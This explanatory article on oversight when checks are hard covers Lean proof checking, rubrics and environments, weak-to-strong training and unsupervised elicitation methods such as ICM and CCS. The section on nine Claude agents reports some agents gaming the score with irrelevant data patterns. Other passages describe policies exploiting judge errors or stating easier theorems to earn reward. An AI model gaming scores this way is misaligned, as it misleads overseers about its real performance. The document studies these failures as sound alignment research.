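Proof checkers can be used on proofs too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers occur. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof came with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean version has about 17 million lines.

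One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent kernel accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations the main theorems depend on.

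Nobody could have reached that verdict in a day by reading. On 22 November, Rubinstein's own guide to the argument, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The people who built Lean had not proved the theorem and didn't need to know how to, because their check was sound enough to certify a proof beyond anything they had produced themselves.

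The result is weaker evidence about training. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and a check that can certify such a proof may not be enough to teach a model to find one. AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, provides more direct evidence because it proves intermediate steps using AlphaProof, which learned from Lean's checks. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved only 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

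### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis this was a minor concern, since the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had examined it. Newer theorems often lack such a statement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's count that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything.

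This matters for training if the model writes both the statement and the proof, because it can then earn the reward by stating and proving something easier. A human or model therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original, but this leaves much less to check than the whole proof. *AIProver*, a system that translates written proofs into Lean, leaves this comparison to a judge. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes 17 million lines, while the statement takes only a few, though the reader also has to trust the definitions behind it.

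Within mathematics, the need to translate proofs into a formal language also limits what proof checkers can cover. *OpenProver* (2026) notes that putting a proof into Lean is often harder than finding it in ordinary language, although the gap should shrink as Lean's library grows.

### Environments and rubrics

For most other work, developers have to build the check along with the task. They call the result an environment, meaning a setting in which a model can act and a program that scores what it does. The setting might be a copy of an online shop in which the model has to order a particular item. Laboratories buy many environments from outside companies. The technology news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, about 2,000 times the price of the small preference-data contract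 that Lambert describes.

Reviewing the checks adds more work. Choosing the tasks for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, roughly ten for every task that OpenAI kept, and the later audit took at least 800 more. Programmers had already written the tests for these tasks, so building an environment from scratch takes even more work.

Where no program can score the answer, developers can use a rubric, a list of specific criteria with a weight for each. If $s_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

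$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the summary of a long report, a rubric might give 5 points for the main conclusion, 3 for the estimated cost and 2 for avoiding claims that the report doesn't make. A summary that leaves out only the cost would get 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. A language model usually decides whether a response meets each criterion. Judging one criterion at a time is easier than rating the whole summary, and a developer can see why a response scored badly.

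Writing checks by hand can take a lot of work. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote about 48,500 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) instead used language models to write such criteria, guided by reference answers. Training on these criteria gave better results on HealthBench than training on a single overall rating from a model.

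Rubrics have the same two weaknesses as the faulty tests. A policy can satisfy every criterion and still fail at something nobody listed, and a criterion can penalise a good answer that takes another approach. Rubrics also depend on a model to apply them, so a policy can learn to exploit that model's errors, as it can with a reward model. For the side effects of a new drug, a rubric could reward a prediction for considering the dose and the effects of similar drugs, but not for being right. OpenAI itself returned to human graders for GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. The company calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

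### Whether engineered feedback scales

He and colleagues expect external rewards to go furthest, and say the main challenges ahead are developing diverse verifiable environments and extending such checks to new sciences. On this view, people put their effort into building a check, which can then score any number of attempts. One short program, for example, can check any solution to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Absolute Zero goes further by having the model write its own programming problems and running the code to get the answers. Developers can also convert existing material. Nemotron-CrossThink turns web questions in fields such as law and physics into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark.

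The opposing view, close to that of Sick and colleagues, is that environments are labels in another form. This fits the converted web questions well, because a person had to supply the answers, and it fits SWE-bench Verified, where every task needed its own tests and reviewers. It fits Lean much less well, because a proof checker requires almost no human work for each additional problem. A software task requires considerable work, and a medical rubric written by physicians requires even more.

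Even a check that takes a lot of work to build may be worthwhile if the alternative is the model's own judgment. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, which a computer can generate together with their solutions. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model solved 31.0% of the puzzles at first. Training on its own judgments raised this to 44.8% at best, while training on the true answers raised it to 53.3%. The gap was much smaller for the larger 12B model (52.8% against 53.6%), so a check adds less where a model can already judge its own work.

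The optimistic view also depends on skills carrying over from tasks with checks to tasks without them, as no one can build an environment for everything. The same experiment gives a modest reason to doubt that they will. The researchers trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on larger ones. One round of training with true answers raised the 4B model's accuracy from 62.0% to 78.4% on the small puzzles, but only from 10.3% to 21.4% on puzzles with six to eight people. The model still failed most of the larger puzzles even though they follow the same rules, and carrying a skill from programming to medicine is a much larger step than going from small puzzles to large ones.

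A simulator could in principle check drugs the way Lean checks proofs. But it would have to reproduce the human body accurately enough to replace a clinical trial, and pharmacologists who could build it would already know most of what they want the language model to learn.

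## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

Where nobody can build a reliable check, developers have to train models on judgements that are sometimes wrong. The trained model can still make fewer mistakes than its supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models almost always became more accurate than the small ones. The gain varied widely between tasks and was smallest for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human judgements today.

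### A small model in place of the human supervisor

In this analogy, the small model stands for people and the large one for a future system that knows more than they do. Sandwiching needs both non-experts and experts, but here a small model and an answer key take their places, so researchers can repeat the experiment cheaply on any task with known answers. The OpenAI team followed three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of the correctly labelled examples, and have it label the other half.
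2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, though the student may still make mistakes. The measure is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 62%, one extra correct answer in 100 would raise the PGR by 0.5.

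Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The language tasks used 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The models also had to name the best next move in chess puzzles and, for reward modelling, predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

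| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that lets the student disagree |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the responses |

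For a given chess supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew. Some students with much weaker supervisors even played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. This harm may not show up in the PGR, which compares the student with its supervisor rather than with its own earlier performance. The team got better results by training in stages. The small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

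For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, but most of the gap remained. They conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models well beyond human ability.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore mixed the supervisor's labels with the student's own predictions:

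$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The cross-entropy CE is lowest when the student's probability equals the mixture of $f_w(x)$ and $\hat{f}(x)$. The weight $\alpha$ on $\hat{f}(x)$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor.

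Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. In plain training, the target is 0.7, which pulls the student towards "yes". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student still answers "no".

This confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made smaller students slightly worse. The team set the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers in each batch counted as yes, which is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from the confidence loss, suggesting that students gain more when their predictions are less spread out.

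The research group EleutherAI replicated the basic effect with open models but did not confirm the benefit of the confidence loss. It used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, which was not statistically significant. However, Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at about this model size. EleutherAI then had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on those labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

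### Why a student can beat its teacher

A model that has read millions of reviews can already distinguish praise from complaint. On this account, the knowledge comes from pretraining, and the labels only indicate that the developer wants reviews sorted this way, which they can do even if many are wrong. A student scores higher than its supervisor when it corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it adds. If the supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right, a student that corrects 20 of the 40 errors but gets 5 of the other 60 questions wrong scores 75.

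Two of the OpenAI team's results support this account. On many of the seven tasks tested, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, so they must already have had most of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal activations. A simple classifier trained on those activations with correct labels was 72% accurate before the fine-tuning and 78% accurate after it, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the full model on correct labels.

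The supervisor can contribute knowledge too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with only 70%. It argues that the two models know different things because the supervisor has trained on the task. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of training, where the supervisor teaches an easy, specialised skill to a student that already has a harder, general one.

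Whether the student copies the supervisor's errors depends largely on how predictable those errors are. Random errors follow no pattern the student could learn. But if the supervisor marks every long answer as correct, the student can learn that rule as easily as the real task. Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. Students trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than those labels, but students that could reproduce the errors exactly were hardly more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

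In the most extreme test, the team added the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

More training also makes the student copy its supervisor more. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of models trained on other models' outputs, found that a larger student beats its teacher only when data is limited, and ends up matching it when there is enough data. In the mathematical model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, too much training on the supervisor's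 labels can also make the student forget the harder skill. In continual learning, a steady supply of labels from the same weak supervisors could therefore gradually pull a model down to their level.

### Nine Claude agents look for a better method

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate research on this problem. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including critic training and unsupervised elicitation, which trains a model on labels it finds mutually consistent. Their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

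Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, the researchers' code and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared their findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five more days, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

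The best method that the technical account describes in detail scored 0.93. It has three stages:

- **Find a signal inside the student.** The method looks for a pattern in the student's activations that gives consistent verdicts when the two responses swap places. Such a pattern can separate better responses from worse ones but doesn't show which side is better, so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels.
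- **Train on the more reliable labels.** The student trains mostly on examples where this signal and the supervisor agree.
- **Adjust the student without labels.** The method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident and less dependent on the order of the responses. It then combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

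Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines its label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor chooses B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

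The student therefore trains on a label that favours A, even though the supervisor chose differently. A simpler method, which scored 0.68, trains first on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The two higher-scoring methods use the student's judgement to correct the labels, which fits the idea that the student already had most of the knowledge.

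The comparison with the two researchers favours the agents, because they started from the researchers' code and could submit unlimited attempts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search. Some agents also gamed the score, for example by using patterns in the data that had nothing to do with the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied their two selected methods to new tasks, changing only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgment before training, which was much weaker on code.

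The team also tried the reliability-estimating method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which responses people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. When the model had to choose between two responses with a single token, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and they had not tried letting it reason before choosing. Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the Qwen student, so a method that depends on a student's knowledge can fail even when the student probably has plenty of it.

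Searching on several tests at once may produce methods that generalise better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on a different problem, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery, with three to five tests for each. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

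### Are people like small models?

People make different mistakes from a small language model, and a strong model may copy human mistakes more easily. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model to predict what people will say, including when they are wrong, but does not specifically teach it to predict a smaller model's errors. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have inflated their results. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, which is encouraging, but little of the students' improvement over the supervisor remained when its verdict was included in the question, where it was easy to copy.

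Human confidence is also a less reliable guide to accuracy than the small models' confidence. Their labels were usually well calibrated, meaning that a label given with 80% confidence was right about 80% of the time. But in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, most of the errors in the pooled answers had maximum confidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the student's success depends on the supervisor's calibration as well as its accuracy.

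The student can add confident errors of its own. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), a study using preference data, warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples its supervisor doesn't understand, and that average accuracy can hide this. It suggests treating high variance in the student's predictions as an early warning. As a partial remedy, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes leaving out weak labels that are likely to harm the student.

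It isn't clear that the student should overrule its supervisor on preferences. A programmer who wrongly believes that some code is safe needs a model that disagrees, but a model should learn a user's preference for short answers. The confidence loss treats disagreement the same way in both cases.

### Knowledge the student may not have

The text used to train GPT-4 probably contained questions much like those in the language tasks, with answers written by people. A future model may know things that nobody has written down, which could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues address this concern with an experiment on images, in which AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised a vision model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore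 draw out knowledge that a model never saw expressed as answers.

The student still had to learn the relevant features from the pictures. Labels can't elicit knowledge that the student lacks. A model trained on text about similar compounds may predict some side effects of a new drug better than the people labelling its training data, but it can't predict an effect that has no precedent in that text. The same applies to any fact newer than the model's training data, unless the labels supply it.

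People may be able to label easy cases correctly and hope that the model generalizes to hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training or slightly worse.

### Measuring the gap without the answers

Computing PGR requires ground truth both to score the models and to train the ceiling model. Neither is possible in the situation the experiments are meant to represent. Burns and colleagues used correct answers many times while developing their methods, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks for the final tests. Anthropic's agents depended on correct answers even more, since every score the agents received was based on those answers.

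The experiments aren't circular, because researchers can develop a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, provided that it works the same way there. Anthropic hopes to take methods that succeed across many kinds of task and use them to train models for research that is hard to evaluate. But the agents' second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and a negative PGR on code, and researchers could detect the failure only because they had the correct answers. Because its own results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI likewise concludes that a developer needs some source of truth more reliable than the weak supervisor to confirm that a model has generalised as intended.

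In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) see two ways forward. One is to develop a theory of generalisation that can predict when a method will carry over to a new task. Existing theory explains why students can beat their supervisors and gives reasons not to train for too long, but it doesn't provide such predictions. The other is to evaluate the hard task better, for example with the kinds of help people had in the critique and sandwiching experiments. To test either approach, they suggest using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, because the answers exist but the model can't have read them.

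## Training a model on labels it finds mutually consistent

If a student model's ability comes mostly from pretraining, as the weak-to-strong experiments suggest, developers might be able to do without the weak supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another according to a pretrained model, and developers then train the model on those labels. This is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has without giving it any labels. ICM performed nearly as well as training on correct labels on two benchmarks and better than training on crowdsourced human labels on a third. Later tests of similar methods went much worse when the data contained patterns that the model picked up more readily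 than truth.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

Every example is a claim to label true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". The score of a set $D$ of labelled claims is

$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D), \qquad \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The term $\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)$ measures mutual predictability. For each claim $x_i$, the model's prompt contains all the other claims and their labels, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the label $y_i$. The sum of the log probabilities is close to zero when every label is easy to predict from the rest, and very negative when the labels follow no pattern the model can detect. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both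 labelled true. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the team sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

Mutual predictability alone has a trivial solution, which is to label every claim "true" so that every label is easy to predict. Counting contradictions rules this out when claims come in opposing pairs, because A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Without this check, the search almost always ended in the trivial solution on the preference task, but rarely did on questions about common misconceptions.

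### The search, run by hand on four sums

Two thousand claims have $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, too many to compare. ICM therefore improves one set of labels step by step, using a version of simulated annealing. This search technique sometimes accepts a worse set early on to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often over time.

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
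2. Pick a claim. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Propose the label that the model finds more likely, given all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two conflicting claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the new set if its score is higher. If the score changes by $\Delta \le 0$, accept it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

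The temperature $T$ at step $n$ is $10/(1 + 0.99 \log n)$, with a minimum of 0.01. It falls from 10 at the first step to 1.8 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000.

The example below starts with two random labels instead of eight and uses invented probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right label for a claim a probability of 0.6 when as many of the other labels are right as wrong. That probability rises to 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 when right labels outnumber wrong ones by one, two or three, and falls to 0.4, 0.25 or 0.15 when wrong labels lead by the same margins.

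| Stage | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | true | true | – | −126 |
| Propose a label for the first claim | true | true | true | – | −168 |
| Repair the contradiction | true | false | true | – | −16 |
| Label the last claim | true | false | true | false | −10 |

At the start, one label is wrong and one is right, and the score is 50 × (log 0.2 + log 0.4) = −126. The search picks 7 + 5 = 12. The model slightly favours "true", which contradicts the label on 7 + 5 = 13. Labelling only 7 + 5 = 12 true gives a score of −16, labelling only 7 + 5 = 13 true gives −161, and labelling both false gives −166. ICM selects the first option and accepts it because −16 is higher than the starting score of −126. Adding the last label then raises the score to −10.

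The contradiction itself accounted for only 2 of the 168 points, which helps explain why the penalty alone left many contradictions and why the team added the repair step.

Suppose the last claim had instead been a harder sum, for which the model gave its preferred label a probability of only 0.6. Adding that label would have lowered the score by about 17. The search would have accepted it about 5% of the time at step 2 and about one time in a million at step 1,000. ICM therefore tends to label easy claims first. In practice, ICM took two to four steps per label. Its accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

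### Results on three benchmarks and one superhuman task

Wen and colleagues used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. Each task had between 2,000 and 2,600 training claims. On GSM8K, the model judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. On TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On Alpaca, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

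| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, asked directly | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuned on crowdsourced labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

Each Alpaca training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four people. ICM's advantage on Alpaca therefore means it predicted the majority view better than training on individual opinions did.

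ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. In the weak-to-strong experiments, random errors did less harm than systematic ones, but the settings differ, since Wen and colleagues put the labels in the prompt for their comparison instead of fine-tuning on them.

The team tested ICM on a task where models outperform people. Each example paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task was to identify the man's post. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% when trained on ICM's labels, about the same as when trained on correct labels, so its accuracy did not depend on people being able to do the task well.

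### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Thousands of real conversations were too long to fit in one prompt, so the team divided the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and had it relabel the remaining part. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and ran 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning against it. They trained a second assistant the same way, using human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in production.

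The two assistants scored about the same on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the team suspects the human labels were particularly good. The scores came from Claude 4 Opus's production reward model, so they don't measure how people would rate the assistants.

The results are less favourable to ICM when the reward models are compared directly. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels. The method's LessWrong announcement, *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, reported that the Haiku assistant also beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two hard sets of questions, the human-supervised Sonnet model was right 66% of the time, while most of the others were close to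 chance. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to overtake human labels as models surpass people on more tasks, but of these two models, the stronger one gained more from good human labels.

### How much of the result needs ICM

Simpler methods do nearly as well on the same benchmarks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that just giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what the task is.

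The team then tried bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples for the next. Bootstrapping combined with removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap, without searching for mutually predictable labels. It was also much faster, labelling 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours on four high-end chips to label 256. ICM has to recheck the existing labels whenever it considers a new one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of claims.

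Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. When they ran the published code with the same settings, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and a developer without the correct answers would not have known when to stop.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate flaw, because ICM's consistency rule for that benchmark used the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same correct label, so the rule required ICM to label them all true or all false. A model that knew only that London is a capital could therefore label all four correctly.

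With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points. The simpler unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. In some runs, their accuracy collapsed to 50–55%. The team did not test ICM at this size. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do. If so, a model that keeps learning would soon use up the benefit of elicitation.

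### Why consistent answers tend to be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation that also covers bootstrapping and debate. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. ICM's score is similar, but it is based on the probability of each label given all the others, not just the earlier ones.

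The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by choosing the best answer to each question separately. In one example, the probability of having mayonnaise with both burgers and fries is 30%, and four combinations without mayonnaise have a probability of 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%) and ketchup is likewise more likely than mayonnaise on fries.

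For factual questions, the probabilities come from pretraining. True statements describe the same world, so they tend to support one another in the text a model was trained on, and a false statement usually conflicts with many others. On this account, the supervision comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text. Qiu and colleagues prove that judging coherence by the best available model of the data maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They caution that the proof doesn't show that coherence works better in practice than other methods.

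In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one separately, but the honest solutions scored higher when it measured how well the solutions in a group predicted one another. The deception was artificial, so the result may not hold for a model that has learned to deceive.

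One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretraining text contradicts most such theories, which lowers their score, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. This argument is weakest where the text is wrong. For example, if researchers had long assumed that a class of drugs was safe for the liver, the label "safe" for a new drug in that class would fit everything the model had read, even if the label was wrong.

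### Consistent labels that have nothing to do with truth

In the four-sum example, reversing every correct label creates no contradictions and gives a score of −33. The correct labels score −10, so the search ranks them higher, but only because the invented probabilities slightly favoured right answers.

Research on an earlier method shows how serious this problem can be. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations. It pairs each yes-or-no question with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and the answer "no" ($x^-$). The classifier gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

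$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the classifier from always answering 0.5. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained on correct labels. When misleading examples in the prompt cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS still reached 83.8%.

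Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a classifier can minimize these two terms without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a classifier can output $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, the lowest value possible, even if the classifier only checks whether the number of words is even.

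The property CCS finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the model. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the classifiers' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and they often detected the added word instead. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers predicted her opinion. The team expects later methods to have the same problem, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be consistent.

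Wen and colleagues intended mutual predictability to solve this problem, and ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points on their three benchmarks. But Alice's opinions are also predictable from one another. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained classifiers on activations, one inspired by ICM's objective did about as well as CCS, so mutual predictability may explain less of ICM's lead on the benchmarks than it seems to.

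The prominent concept also has to be the one the developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with good poetry. No unsupervised method could discover such a preference, and many real preferences are just as particular. The team therefore still wants people to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

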